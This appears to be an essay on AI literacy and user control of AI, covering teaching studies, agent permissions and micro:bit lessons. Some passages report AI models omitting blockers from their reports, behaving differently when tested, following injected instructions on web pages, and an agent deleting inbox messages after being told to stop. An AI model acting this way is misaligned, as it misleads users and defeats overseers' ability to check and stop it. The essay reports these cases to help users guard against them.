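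Instructions in plain language are more ambiguous than instructions in BASIC. Suppose Meera tells an agent to remove the old customers from the mailing list. She means those who have closed their accounts, but "old customers" could also mean anyone who has not bought anything for a year. A BBC Micro would have printed "Mistake" and done nothing. An agent may ask her which she means, or it may act on the likelier reading and delete the wrong people. Dijkstra, a harsh critic of BASIC, made this point in the late 1970s when he argued against programming in ordinary language. He thought the great merit of formal notation was its narrowness, because it rules out nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native tongue.

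The argument therefore holds for directing the agent but not for predicting what it will do. Meera can partly make up for this by asking to see the names before anything happens to them. That takes her a minute, and it restores a step that BASIC forced on its users, who had to work out what the machine would do before it did it. If she asks for a program instead, the agent can write four hundred lines that she cannot read, and when the result is wrong she is no better off than someone who bought the software in a shop.

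### When an agent leaves something out

When a BBC Micro could not finish a job, it stopped and displayed an error message, if only a terse one such as "No such variable at line 20". The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers cases in which a model runs into an obstacle and fails to report it. According to OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most other tests of this kind. But in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

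Suppose Meera, in Leeds, gives an agent access to a folder and asks it to match the month's 47 supplier invoices with the bank statement. One invoice is a scan that will not open. The agent matches the other 46 correctly and states in a clear report that the accounts agree. Everything in the report about those 46 is true, but it doesn't mention the missing invoice, so reading it more carefully will not help her. She will find the problem only by checking the report against something else. She might count the invoices in the folder, or add up the matched amounts and see that they fall short of the total on the statement.

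OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its agent for programmers, substantially reduced these omissions. A few sentences from the provider can therefore change an agent's behaviour considerably, even if the user adds nothing. Meera can do something similar by ending her request with "List anything you could not open or finish." She should still count the invoices, because the instructions made omissions rarer but did not eliminate them.

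Ordinary users can't safely leave testing to OpenAI. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads these documents closely and is usually pessimistic about them, argues that test scores will become more misleading as this tendency grows, so a model with the same scores as its predecessor may be worse. People outside the company can't easily tell whether he is right. But if a model behaves differently when tested, users have good reason to check the work it does on their own files.

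### What remains in the user's hands

A good deal remains, although most of it concerns the work around an AI system rather than the system itself.

- Users decide what to delegate. The easiest work to hand over is work they can check quickly or whose failure would cost little. Meera might delegate the first draft of every reminder letter but keep the decision about which customers to take to court.
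- They grant permissions. An agent can match invoices with access to one folder and no power to send email or make payments. This matters even when the model is good, because a web page or an incoming message can contain instructions that an agent may follow as if its user had typed them. If it has no access to the firm's bank account, no such message can make it pay anyone.
- They choose what to share and which data settings to use. In August 2025 Anthropic asked users of its consumer products whether it might train models on their conversations, with the switch already set to yes. People who clicked through without reading had made a choice too. The surest protection is to leave Mr Hughes's name and bank details out of the request.
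- They can check results against something the system did not produce, such as a bank statement, an original document or a colleague who knows the subject.
- They can stop. Closing a chat ends the matter, but stopping an agent prevents only its next action. Meera can make stopping worth more by giving the agent a copy of the mailing list, so that the original survives any mistake.
- They can refuse, and write the letter themselves.

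Refusing to use an AI system works best for people who use it by choice. It is much less effective when an employer has bought the system, or when an organisation uses it to sort the person's job application. In those cases, people can only object. In Britain, someone who receives a significant decision made by a computer alone, such as a loan refusal, can ask for a person to review it, and can complain to the data protection regulator if nobody does. But they have to know that a computer made the decision, and they may never find out unless they ask.

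Objections carry more weight when many people make them. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the model for paying subscribers within days, though it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Hollywood's screenwriters won a firmer commitment in 2023, after a strike of almost five months. Their contract lets a writer use AI if the studio agrees, and forbids the studio from requiring it. The writers needed a union to win that clause, but they didn't need to know how a language model works.

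## Do people who are taught about AI control it better?

Meera, the imagined bookkeeper in Leeds, has no union contract limiting the use of AI, as Hollywood's screenwriters do, so she must rely on what she knows. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that teaching can change how people use a chatbot, sometimes after only two hours. But researchers have mostly tested people within days of the lesson, and have often asked them only how much they thought they had learnt.

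### Self-ratings and tests

Researchers can measure AI literacy by asking people how good they are with AI, testing what they know, or watching them work with it. Asking is the easiest method and for years was the most common. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) cites a review that had found 16 AI literacy scales by mid-2024, 13 of them self-ratings.

In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan rate themselves on 15 statements and answer 25 multiple-choice questions about classroom situations. In one question, the teachers had to pick the task that called for a chatbot with its temperature (the setting for randomness) set high. The right answer was brainstorming new costumes for characters in a computer game, and one wrong answer was writing a step-by-step guide to winning the game. The correlations between self-ratings and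 test results ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some teachers overrated themselves and others underrated themselves.

Verí pooled three studies of German-speaking adults, with 2,765 participants in total, and found a correlation of 0.055 between self-ratings and tested knowledge. Self-ratings therefore accounted for about 0.3 per cent (the square of the correlation) of the differences in tested knowledge. All three studies came from one research programme, and the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to about 0.16. Even at 0.16, a college would learn almost nothing useful by asking applicants how good they were with AI.

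One reason for the mismatch is that self-ratings partly measure confidence. *A Bayesian meta-analysis of the association between AI literacy and self-efficacy* (Wan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies of 25,251 university students. It found a correlation of about 0.5 between AI literacy and self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own abilities. Some kinds of self-rated AI literacy were more closely linked to self-efficacy than objective measures were. Beginners also don't know what they have yet to learn, so they have little to judge themselves against. When 139 medical students took a course described in *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students*, their average self-rating rose from 3.57 to 4.23, a large gain. The students felt more capable, but their self-ratings can't establish whether their skills improved.

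Questions about habits seem to work better than questions about skill. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire about how people check and think about AI output. People who scored higher also judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking exercise with a chatbot.

Knowledge tests have limits too. In a US Navy training programme for robotics work, *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) compared a general AI literacy test with questions built around realistic jobs. Scores on the general test did not seem to reflect what trainees had learnt on their AI course. The job-based questions were often better at predicting how trainees did on practical tasks, but the general test was better at predicting how well they explained their choices.

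### Who trusts AI, and who misjudges it?

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) used objective tests of knowledge and found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, the opposite of what most people expect. Their paper in the *Journal of Marketing* explains that people with less knowledge were more likely to see AI as magical when it did something that seemed to need human qualities. Willingness to use AI isn't a mistake in itself, so a course that made AI seem less magical might make people choosier, or it might put them off a tool that would have helped them.

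*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this, because it found that people with higher AI literacy judged their own results less accurately. But the study measured literacy with a self-rating scale, so its "literate" participants were people who thought they understood AI. The 246 participants used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Most put each question to ChatGPT only once and accepted the answer, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

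The two results fit together if tested knowledge makes people warier and a high opinion of one's own skill makes them less careful. A review, *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), describes a similar pattern in other research. Beginners often reject AI altogether, people with moderate knowledge are best at matching their trust to the system, and very heavy users may rely on it too much. All of these studies compare different people, so they can't show that a lesson would change how someone uses AI.

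People may also accept wrong answers because they don't care enough to check. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment that tested this by paying people for accuracy. The researchers chose an AI model that was usually wrong on their questions. Without payment, participants who didn't have the model got 27 per cent right, and those who had it got 9 per cent right. Payment raised the score of those with the model only to 16 per cent. Some carelessness was involved, then, but most of the loss in accuracy remained.

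### Suspicion is easier to teach than judgement

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes an experiment run in October 2024 with 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Puppart and Aru randomly assigned pupils to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text, which took about four minutes and also explained how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely. Each pupil then worked on eight mathematical puzzles with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer beside each one. Half of the answers were wrong.

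| Text | Accepted ChatGPT's right answers | Accepted its wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction only (17 pupils) | 81% | 56% |
| Longer text (19 pupils) | 63% | 49% |

In groups this small, the difference in wrong answers accepted could easily be chance, though the difference in right answers accepted probably was not. Pupils who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they became more suspicious of it, not clearly better at spotting its mistakes.

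This kind of suspicion does more harm as chatbots improve. With half of the answers wrong, pupils who read only the introduction were right to accept or reject an answer about 62 per cent of the time, and those who read the longer text 57 per cent. If only one answer in twenty had been wrong and the pupils had behaved in the same way, the figures would have been 79 and 63 per cent. The puzzles were meant for children of about thirteen, and the ChatGPT model of 2024 got several of them wrong. Current models solve far harder problems, so a pupil who remembers only that ChatGPT is bad at maths remembers something that is no longer true.

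Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau of Paderborn University got a similar result when they asked people to sort images of shapes with advice from an AI system, and made the advice worse as the experiment went on. According to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to harm it.

A warning did help people resist persuasion by a chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, who discussed a political question with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a few sentences explaining that a language model can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Without the warning, people's opinions moved about eight points on a 100-point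 scale in the chatbot's direction. The warning cut that shift roughly in half. Telling people as well which way the chatbot would argue had no measurable further effect. General trust in AI hardly changed.

A person can resist a one-sided argument by discounting all of it, but somebody doing a puzzle has to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and a general warning doesn't help with that. Orchinik and Rand measured opinions immediately after the conversation, so nobody knows whether the warning would still have worked a month later. There is some evidence that the warning works with more than one AI product. The first experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the second used xAI's Grok 4.5, with the same warning, though the second result was borderline on its own.

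### Two hours of practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a hands-on, two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learnt how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. Then, in small groups, they took a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. BBC Micro owners fixed faulty loops in their programs in much the same way.

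Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the researchers had left important information out of half of the prompts without telling the pupils. Pupils from the workshop accepted 52 per cent of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67 per cent for the others. After accepting one, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct.

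Their final marks were only slightly better, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3. A pupil who notices that an answer is poor still has to know enough science to write a better one. Pupils' earlier answers to questionnaires about their attitudes to AI were unrelated to their marks. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable instead of assigning pupils at random, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. If the absentees were mostly weaker pupils, the comparison overstates the workshop's benefit. Nobody tested the pupils again later.

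There is less evidence for other inventive lessons. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), adults played a game in which they took the part of a language model in training. Afterwards the 141 players rated their AI literacy higher than the 133 people who had not played. The players' trust in AI fell, but it fell by almost as much in the comparison group, whose materials also discussed AI's limitations. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) tested knowledge and found that people learned from both interactive tutorials and ordinary static ones, and that neither kind was better on every topic.

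*Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) comes closest to testing the BBC's hope that people would not feel dominated. One group of students was taught about using AI and the other learnt through experience. Both groups rated their own AI literacy higher immediately afterwards, but neither reported a reliable change in its sense of autonomy and control.

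### How long does it last?

Most of the evidence on how long such teaching lasts comes from subjects older than AI. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) reviews this evidence and notes that the effects of training people to recognise false claims usually wear off within weeks or months. But school lessons and a podcast that taught people rules for judging claims about medical treatments were still helping a year later.

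Trattner's own theory may explain the difference. He thinks people learn to judge claims mainly from the checks they make themselves, even when they get a check wrong, as long as somebody then explains the right answer. Suppose a learner asks a chatbot whether a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, and the only trial was on trained athletes. The chatbot correctly replies that the evidence is insufficient. Copying that answer teaches the learner only about this drink, but if they have to say which change to the trial would make it relevant, they must notice that it studied the wrong people, and they can use the same rule on a claim about a reading app. So far Trattner has supported the theory with simulations but has not tested it on people.

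If he is right, people will learn less from using chatbots as the chatbots improve. People check an automated system more when they have experienced its failures than when they have only been told about them, and a chatbot that is nearly always right fails too rarely to give them much of that experience. A course would have to plant some errors, or set questions like the one about the trial, whose answers can't be copied from the chatbot.

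Practice can also make people's confidence more accurate without improving their skill. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people learnt to recognise blast cells, immature blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. They practised with the right answer after each image, then with an AI system's estimate of the probability, and finally took a test without feedback. The researchers measured calibration, which is perfect when the things a person calls 70 per cent likely turn out to be true 70 per cent of the time. The people whose calibration improved had seen the AI system's original probabilities, which were more cautious but less accurate than an adjusted set. They became more cautious themselves, but improved little or no more than the others at telling the cells apart.

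This caution would be useful to chatbot users, who are often in more danger from unjustified certainty than from ignorance. But the experiment ended with the test, so it doesn't show whether the caution lasted, or whether people would stay cautious with an AI system that sounds more confident.

### Trained doctors and planted errors

Workplace courses are longer, and the people who take them know their subject. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

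Doctors who received sound suggestions scored 85 per cent for their reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. About 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, although this was optional.

The trial included no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have prevented even worse results. But the trial does show that 20 hours of teaching left well-qualified people open to errors in their own field. Meera is better placed in one respect because she can compare an invoice with a bank statement, while these doctors could not examine a patient or order a test.

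Most evaluations of such courses could not have detected this weakness. *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers*, a systematic review of 27 studies, sorts outcomes by level, starting with whether learners liked the course, then what they learnt and whether they behaved differently. Nineteen studies reported learners' reactions, such as satisfaction. Only eight of the 27 were of high quality.

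### Do people use the controls they have?

The most important controls on AI agents are permissions. Verí found no validated test of whether a person can give an agent only the access it needs, notice when its plan is out of date, restore an earlier version after a mistake, and check that it did what it reported. Without such a test, courses can hardly have shown that they improve these skills.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers some evidence of what untrained people do. Yan gave 113 people with no background in software a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond anything the user had asked for. One group approved or blocked each action individually. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions. The third group set its own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for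 spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

People who wrote their own rules got the least protection, although writing rules seems to give users the most control. They blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than people who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the agent kept asking for permission, and they usually said yes. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

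If an agent asks before paying someone, the decision falls to a person who may be busy. Meera's safest rule would be to never let the agent make payments, because she would then have decided before she was tired or in a hurry. A lesson could teach this in ten minutes, and Yan's simulated day would be a good way to test whether people then did it. The money and messages in the experiment weren't real, so people might be more careful with their own.

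They would also need to learn the difference between a setting and a request. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and carried on after being told to stop. Blocking its permission to delete messages would have prevented this, because the software around the agent enforces permissions whatever the model produces.

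### Whose job is it to prevent mistakes?

Literacy teaching can help companies that sell AI systems avoid blame. A supplier that offers a free course on checking answers can respond to any complaint by saying that the customer should have checked. That argument is hard to accept, since doctors in the Pakistani trial did not reliably catch planted errors after 20 hours of training, and few members of the public will get that much.

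A change to the product helped similar doctors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors worked through six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a score and a traffic-light colour based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the suggestions. The likely range was 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit may be small, but it required no further teaching. The company that runs a chatbot can add such a signal for every user, which users can't do themselves.

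Companies may also have a financial reason to leave customers uninformed. Tully and colleagues suggest that firms could benefit from aiming their products at people who know less about AI, and that explaining AI may reduce its appeal. The American Marketing Association, in *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), asks marketers where excitement ends and misleading people begins. Users also depend on companies and testers for basic information. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats educating users as one remedy among several. It points out that a score of 85 per cent on a benchmark means nothing to most people, and proposes plain summaries of how a model is likely to perform.

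The reply is that people who understand AI will demand better products and stricter rules. Somebody who has learnt that a chatbot can have hidden instructions to persuade has a reason to ask for those instructions to be made public, and somebody who understands permissions can refuse an agent that requires access to everything. A little evidence supports the first step in this argument. Verí cites a study of 800 adults in Israel in which people who knew more about how to judge AI's claims, and about its effects on society, trusted it less.

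But lower trust does not always lead to pressure on companies, and neither Clerc and colleagues nor Orchinik and Rand followed their participants to see whether they complained, changed supplier or supported a new law. Pressure also does not always come from knowledge. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in 2025 after protests, but many of the protesters wanted a familiar chatbot, not a safer one. A course could plausibly lead to pressure on companies if it explains how to complain, whom to complain to and what a better product would look like, but this is much less plausible if it ends with advice to check everything.

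### What would a campaign have to measure?

In the 1980s the BBC never tested what viewers had learnt. To know whether a modern campaign had worked, its organisers would have to watch a sample of people use an AI system.

Meera's invoices would make a good test. The organisers could give each person an agent, a bank statement and a folder of 47 invoices, one of which won't open, then record what the person does.

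- Do they limit the agent to the folder, or give it access to email and payments as well?
- Do they notice that the agent's report leaves out one invoice?
- Do they accept the 46 correct matches, or waste an afternoon redoing them? The Estonian experiment shows why a test must count good answers rejected as well as bad ones accepted.
- How sure are they of the result, and how often are they right when they are sure?
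- If the agent starts to do something else, do they stop it, and can they undo the damage?

The task would have to be one the agent could not finish properly alone. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that in many tests of people working with AI, the AI does well without help, so a high score may be little evidence of the person's ability. Verí adds that good marks in one part should not make up for a serious failure in another. Someone who knows a great deal about neural networks but gives the agent power to spend the firm's money should not pass.

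The organisers would also need a fair comparison, which is difficult when anybody can watch a programme. They could choose 4,000 people at random and send half of them a reminder. Suppose 40 per cent of those reminded watch the series and 10 per cent of the others do, and the whole reminded group later scores 3 points higher on average. The reminder caused an extra 30 per cent to watch, so the estimated gain for those people is 3 divided by 0.3, or 10 points. This works only if the reminder affects scores solely by getting people to watch. For the courses that follow the programmes, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) suggests giving a comparison group an unrelated activity of the same length. It also suggests keeping some learners out of the early follow-up tests, because taking a test is a kind of practice.

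The timing of the test matters as much. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), the protection people gain from being warned about misinformation in advance weakens after about 13 days unless someone renews it. A test at the end of the course would miss that, so the organisers would have to test people again several months later. They could then also ask whether people had refused to use an AI system, asked for a human to review a decision, or complained to a company. The supplier would almost certainly have replaced the model by then, so the second test would also show whether what people had learnt about the old model helped them with the new one.

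## Could anything play the part of the BBC Micro for AI?

A teacher who wanted a BBC Micro for AI would have four options. A school or library could keep a small open-weight model on its own computers. Pupils could train a tiny model on the micro:bit, the programmable circuit board that the BBC gave to schools from 2016. A public body could run one chatbot for everybody and promise not to change it. Or teachers could manage without a common tool and teach habits that work with any product. The table compares these options on cost and on four of the properties that made it possible to teach people to control the BBC Micro.

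| Option | Same for everyone | Stays the same | Documented | Open to inspection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on a school computer | Yes, with the same file and settings | For as long as the school keeps the file | Settings, but no rules for the answers | Word probabilities, but no readable program | Free model, fairly recent computer |
| Tiny model trained on a micro:bit | Same tool, but each group's model differs | Until the pupils retrain it | Lesson plans and a user guide | All the training data | From £11.50 a device in 2020; most UK primary schools have a set |
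| Public chatbot | Yes | Only if its operator keeps old versions | The operator could publish its instructions | Very little | Free to learners, paid for by the public |
| Habits taught across products | No | The habits may last, the products won't | Lesson plans | Very little | Mostly teachers' time |

### The BBC's later attempts

The BBC has tried to repeat the Computer Literacy Project both with a machine and without one. Wikipedia's *BBC Computer Literacy Project 2012* describes a plan, known as BBC Hello World, that was not tied to a particular device. It included television and radio programmes, and projects for young people, adults and teachers. Its programming software, BBC Micro 2.0, would have run on Windows, Mac and Linux computers and covered more than half a dozen languages, from Python to PHP. The software might have given learners the common ground that ABC, the shared dialect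 of BASIC, was supposed to provide before the BBC had its own computer.

The plan leaked before the BBC announced it, and the website soon disappeared. According to Wikipedia, the BBC presumably cancelled it. It is unclear whether the lack of a machine had anything to do with that.

In September 2014, as computing entered England's national curriculum, the BBC published programming guides and quizzes on Bitesize and promised accompanying children's programmes. In *BBC revisits the Computer Literacy Project* (2014), bit-tech welcomed the absence of a "questionable commercial tie-up". But the following year the BBC returned to hardware. It developed the micro:bit with 29 partners, according to *The BBC micro:bit* by Devine, Hodges and colleagues, and gave it to about 800,000 pupils aged eleven and twelve.

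*Creating cool stuff* (Sentance, Waite and colleagues, 2017) describes the BBC micro:bit's first months in schools. The devices arrived late, reaching most schools between April and July 2016, near the end of the school year, and came with no set curriculum. Pupils owned them and could take them home, which teachers said made the children feel special. The researchers interviewed 15 teachers and 54 pupils, who liked that the device was easy to use and that they could hold what they had made. One boy described the feeling as "Wow, I've actually created this." The researchers recruited schools through mailshots and a computing teachers' network, so their sample probably included more enthusiasts than a random one would have.

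Enthusiasm was similar in larger surveys. element14 Community's *Celebrating 12 months of BBC micro:bit* reports that 45 per cent of pupils said they would definitely consider studying computing, up from 36 per cent before they used the device. The BBC also publicised a 70 per cent relative increase among girls. If 20 girls in a hundred had said yes beforehand, for example, 34 would have said yes afterwards.

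Between 2023 and 2025 the BBC, the internet registry Nominet and the Micro:bit Educational Foundation, the non-profit that now looks after the device, repeated the exercise for younger children. Nominet's *Celebrating the success of the micro:bit next gen campaign* reports more than 600,000 devices in over 90 per cent of British primary schools. This time the campaign included webinars, local training partners, and appearances on *Blue Peter* and *Newsround*, according to the Foundation's *BBC micro:bit*. Of the girls who remembered being taught with a micro:bit, 81 per cent said they would like a job linked to coding, compared with 37 per cent of those who hadn't been taught with one. The devices may not explain the whole gap, because keen teachers are more likely to use them and girls who liked the lessons are more likely to remember them.

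The Micro:bit Educational Foundation's *Research* page collects evaluations from five countries and the Western Balkans, and almost all the results are about enjoyment, confidence and intentions. Similarly, the BBC knew in the 1980s that people liked its programmes but didn't know what they could do after watching them. A five-year Cambridge study that runs until 2029 may add more evidence, although it also concentrates on attitudes, including pupils' confidence in using technology.

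### Training a model on the wrist

The micro:bit's AI lessons use CreateAI, a free website that grew out of ML-machine, a tool from Aarhus University (*micro:bit CreateAI unleashes AI creativity in classrooms*). The Micro:bit Educational Foundation's *First lessons with micro:bit CreateAI* sets out seven lessons for pupils aged nine to twelve, which teachers can give without any knowledge of AI. In the first two, pupils discuss which technologies use AI and sort cards into categories. They then work with the micro:bit, which contains an accelerometer, a sensor that measures acceleration in three directions.

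1. Pupils choose some movements, such as clapping and waving, and record several samples of each while wearing or holding the device. CreateAI shows each sample as a graph.
2. They delete bad samples, such as a wave that began too late.
3. They train the model. The software adjusts the numbers inside it until it sorts the samples correctly.
4. They test it with new movements and add samples where it goes wrong.
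5. They use it in a program, for example to light up the display when somebody claps, and load it onto the micro:bit.
6. Other pupils try it. It often works less well for them, so the group collects their movements too and trains it again.

A simplified version on paper shows why the last step matters. Suppose the only measurement is the strongest jolt in each sample, in multiples of the force of gravity. One pupil's three waves measure 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, and three claps measure 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8. The averages are 1.5 and 2.6. The simplest rule is to set the boundary halfway between them, at 2.05, and classify anything above it as a clap.

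A second pupil waves more vigorously, at 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3, and the rule classifies all three waves as claps. If the group adds these samples, the average wave rises to 1.85 and the boundary moves to 2.225. The new rule classifies two of the three waves correctly, but a gentle clap of 2.15, which the old rule would have classified correctly, now counts as a wave. CreateAI uses several measurements and a more flexible method, but its users face the same kind of problem and will have to collect more data or choose movements that differ more.

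This is close to what the BASIC learner did with the loop that stopped at 25. But a BASIC programmer who corrected line 10 knew exactly what would happen next, while pupils who add samples can only expect an improvement and have to test the whole model again. In that respect, it introduces AI more accurately than a programming exercise would.

The lessons are cheap to run. The version of the micro:bit that can run machine learning cost £11.50 and up when it appeared in 2020, according to BBC Science Focus' *BBC micro:bit coding computer for kids gets artificial intelligence update*. At that price, a class set of 30 would cost £345, about the 1981 price of one BBC Micro of the better model, not adjusted for inflation. *Physical computing in an AI world* (Doust, 2026) lists the other equipment as a laptop or Chromebook with a suitable browser, a cable and a battery pack. Nobody needs an account,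 and the movement data stays on the pupils' own computers. In Hungary, kits that travel between schools for up to a month spread the cost further.

English schools will soon have a stronger reason to use the lessons. On 3 December 2026 the foundation released free classroom lessons and teacher training for England's proposed computing curriculum (The Datatech Times, *Micro:bit Foundation adds AI literacy courses for England's curriculum*, 2026). The curriculum is expected to include spotting misinformation and protecting privacy online (Woollacott, *AI to become GCSE subject under national curriculum overhaul*, 2026), but sorting arm movements teaches neither directly. In November the foundation announced 7,740 free devices for secondary schools in Greater Manchester (The Datatech Times, *Micro:bit Foundation donates 7,740 devices to Greater Manchester schools*, 2026). Oak National Academy,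 which publishes lessons for teachers in England, has a six-lesson unit for thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds, *Machine learning using the micro:bit*.

It's unclear whether any of this helps a child to use a chatbot, since none of the results on the foundation's research page concerns chatbots. The seven-lesson unit's curriculum links include the idea that generative AI uses probabilities to produce human-like output, but CreateAI doesn't generate anything, which the foundation presents as a safety advantage. Fenton (2026), who works on skills for the British Council, calls the lessons a gateway to broader discussions about AI, which seems fair. Children who have watched their model fail on a classmate have a good reason to ask whose data another system learned from, but they haven't practised checking a paragraph for invented facts. In a study by Clerc and colleagues, French pupils became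 better at questioning a chatbot after a workshop in which they used one.

A larger trial is under way in the United States. According to the Micro:bit Educational Foundation's *The micro:bit CreateAI US pilot project, supported by Google.org* (2026), Google's charitable arm is paying for a pilot of CreateAI in every state, with training for teachers of roughly nine- to fourteen-year-olds. The foundation has promised to share what it learns about how teachers use the materials, but it would be more useful to know how the pupils later use Gemini.

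### A fixed model on a school computer

An open-weight language model is much closer to the chatbots people use. *KI und offene Bildung* (Pietrusky, 2025), a German paper on open education, describes two ways to run and adapt a learning assistant on one's own computer, using open models such as Meta's Llama. One, Open WebUI, gives a local model a chat window like a commercial service's. Pietrusky is mainly concerned with fairness, since paid services shut out some learners. For teaching control, the greater advantage is that nobody can replace the model during the term.

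For a class to get identical answers, everyone needs the same file of weights, the same version of the software, the same standing instructions and exactly the same prompt, including the punctuation. The teacher can confirm that the weights match by comparing a fingerprint, a short code calculated from each file's contents. The class also has to control the randomness in the software's choice of words, either by setting the temperature to zero, so that it always takes the most likely word, or by keeping some randomness and fixing the seed.

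A computer calculates its "random" numbers, starting from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence, so the software makes the same choices every time. BBC BASIC had this feature too. `RND` with a negative number in brackets restarted the sequence, so a programmer could test a game with the same dice rolls. A class could run a prompt with seed 1 and see the same letter on every screen, then run it with seed 2 and see a different one. The pupils would learn that the variation comes from a draw among likely words.

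Small differences in rounding can still alter an answer, as the tests of Llama at zero temperature showed. Identical computers that each handle one request at a time avoid most of this variation. Having one good computer serve thirty pupils through a browser is cheaper, but may bring some of the variation back. The simplest solution is to run the model on the teacher's machine and project the result.

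A model with 8 billion weights needs 16 gigabytes of memory in the format developers usually publish, which uses two bytes per weight. Rounding each weight to half a byte lowers the model's quality somewhat but reduces this to 4 gigabytes, plus a little for the text in progress. The computer also has to read all the weights for each new piece of text, so an ordinary laptop that reads 50 gigabytes a second can produce at most about twelve pieces a second, somewhat faster than most people read. Many school laptops have too little memory for even the rounded model, but one recent machine with 16 gigabytes would be enough for a class demonstration. A model with a trillion weights, like the largest open ones, would need 500 gigabytes after the same rounding, so a library could not run it on an ordinary desktop computer.

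A pupil who owns the model file still can't read it to find out why the model offered Mr Hughes instalments in Meera's letter. Looking at every weight, at one per second, would take more than 250 years and wouldn't explain the decision. No single weight contains it, because each word the model writes depends on calculations that involve nearly all the weights.

Pupils can see the probabilities behind each word, though. Software for local models can show the most likely continuations and their probabilities, which an ordinary chat window hides. For example, given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a model might give Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.2. At a temperature of zero, it will always produce Canberra. At a temperature of 1, about six pupils in a class of thirty will get Sydney, in an equally confident sentence. The class could then add a false hint to the prompt, predict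 which probabilities will rise or fall, and check. They would be studying the model's behaviour from outside, as a biologist studies an animal's, and they could repeat any result.

An author could also write a textbook for a fixed model. It could print fifty prompts with the exact answers, settings and probabilities, though it could not state rules as the BBC Micro's User Guide did. A reader with the same model file and a similar computer could reproduce the answers years later. A book of ChatGPT's answers would be out of date by the time it was published, because the model changes.

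### A public chatbot that doesn't change

The BBC's original project was meant for adults, and few homes or libraries will install a model themselves. A public body could run one for them over the internet. David Reid's proposed BBC platform, "Reith 2.0", is similar, though it is meant to be a trusted source of information. A version that stayed the same would be more useful for learners.

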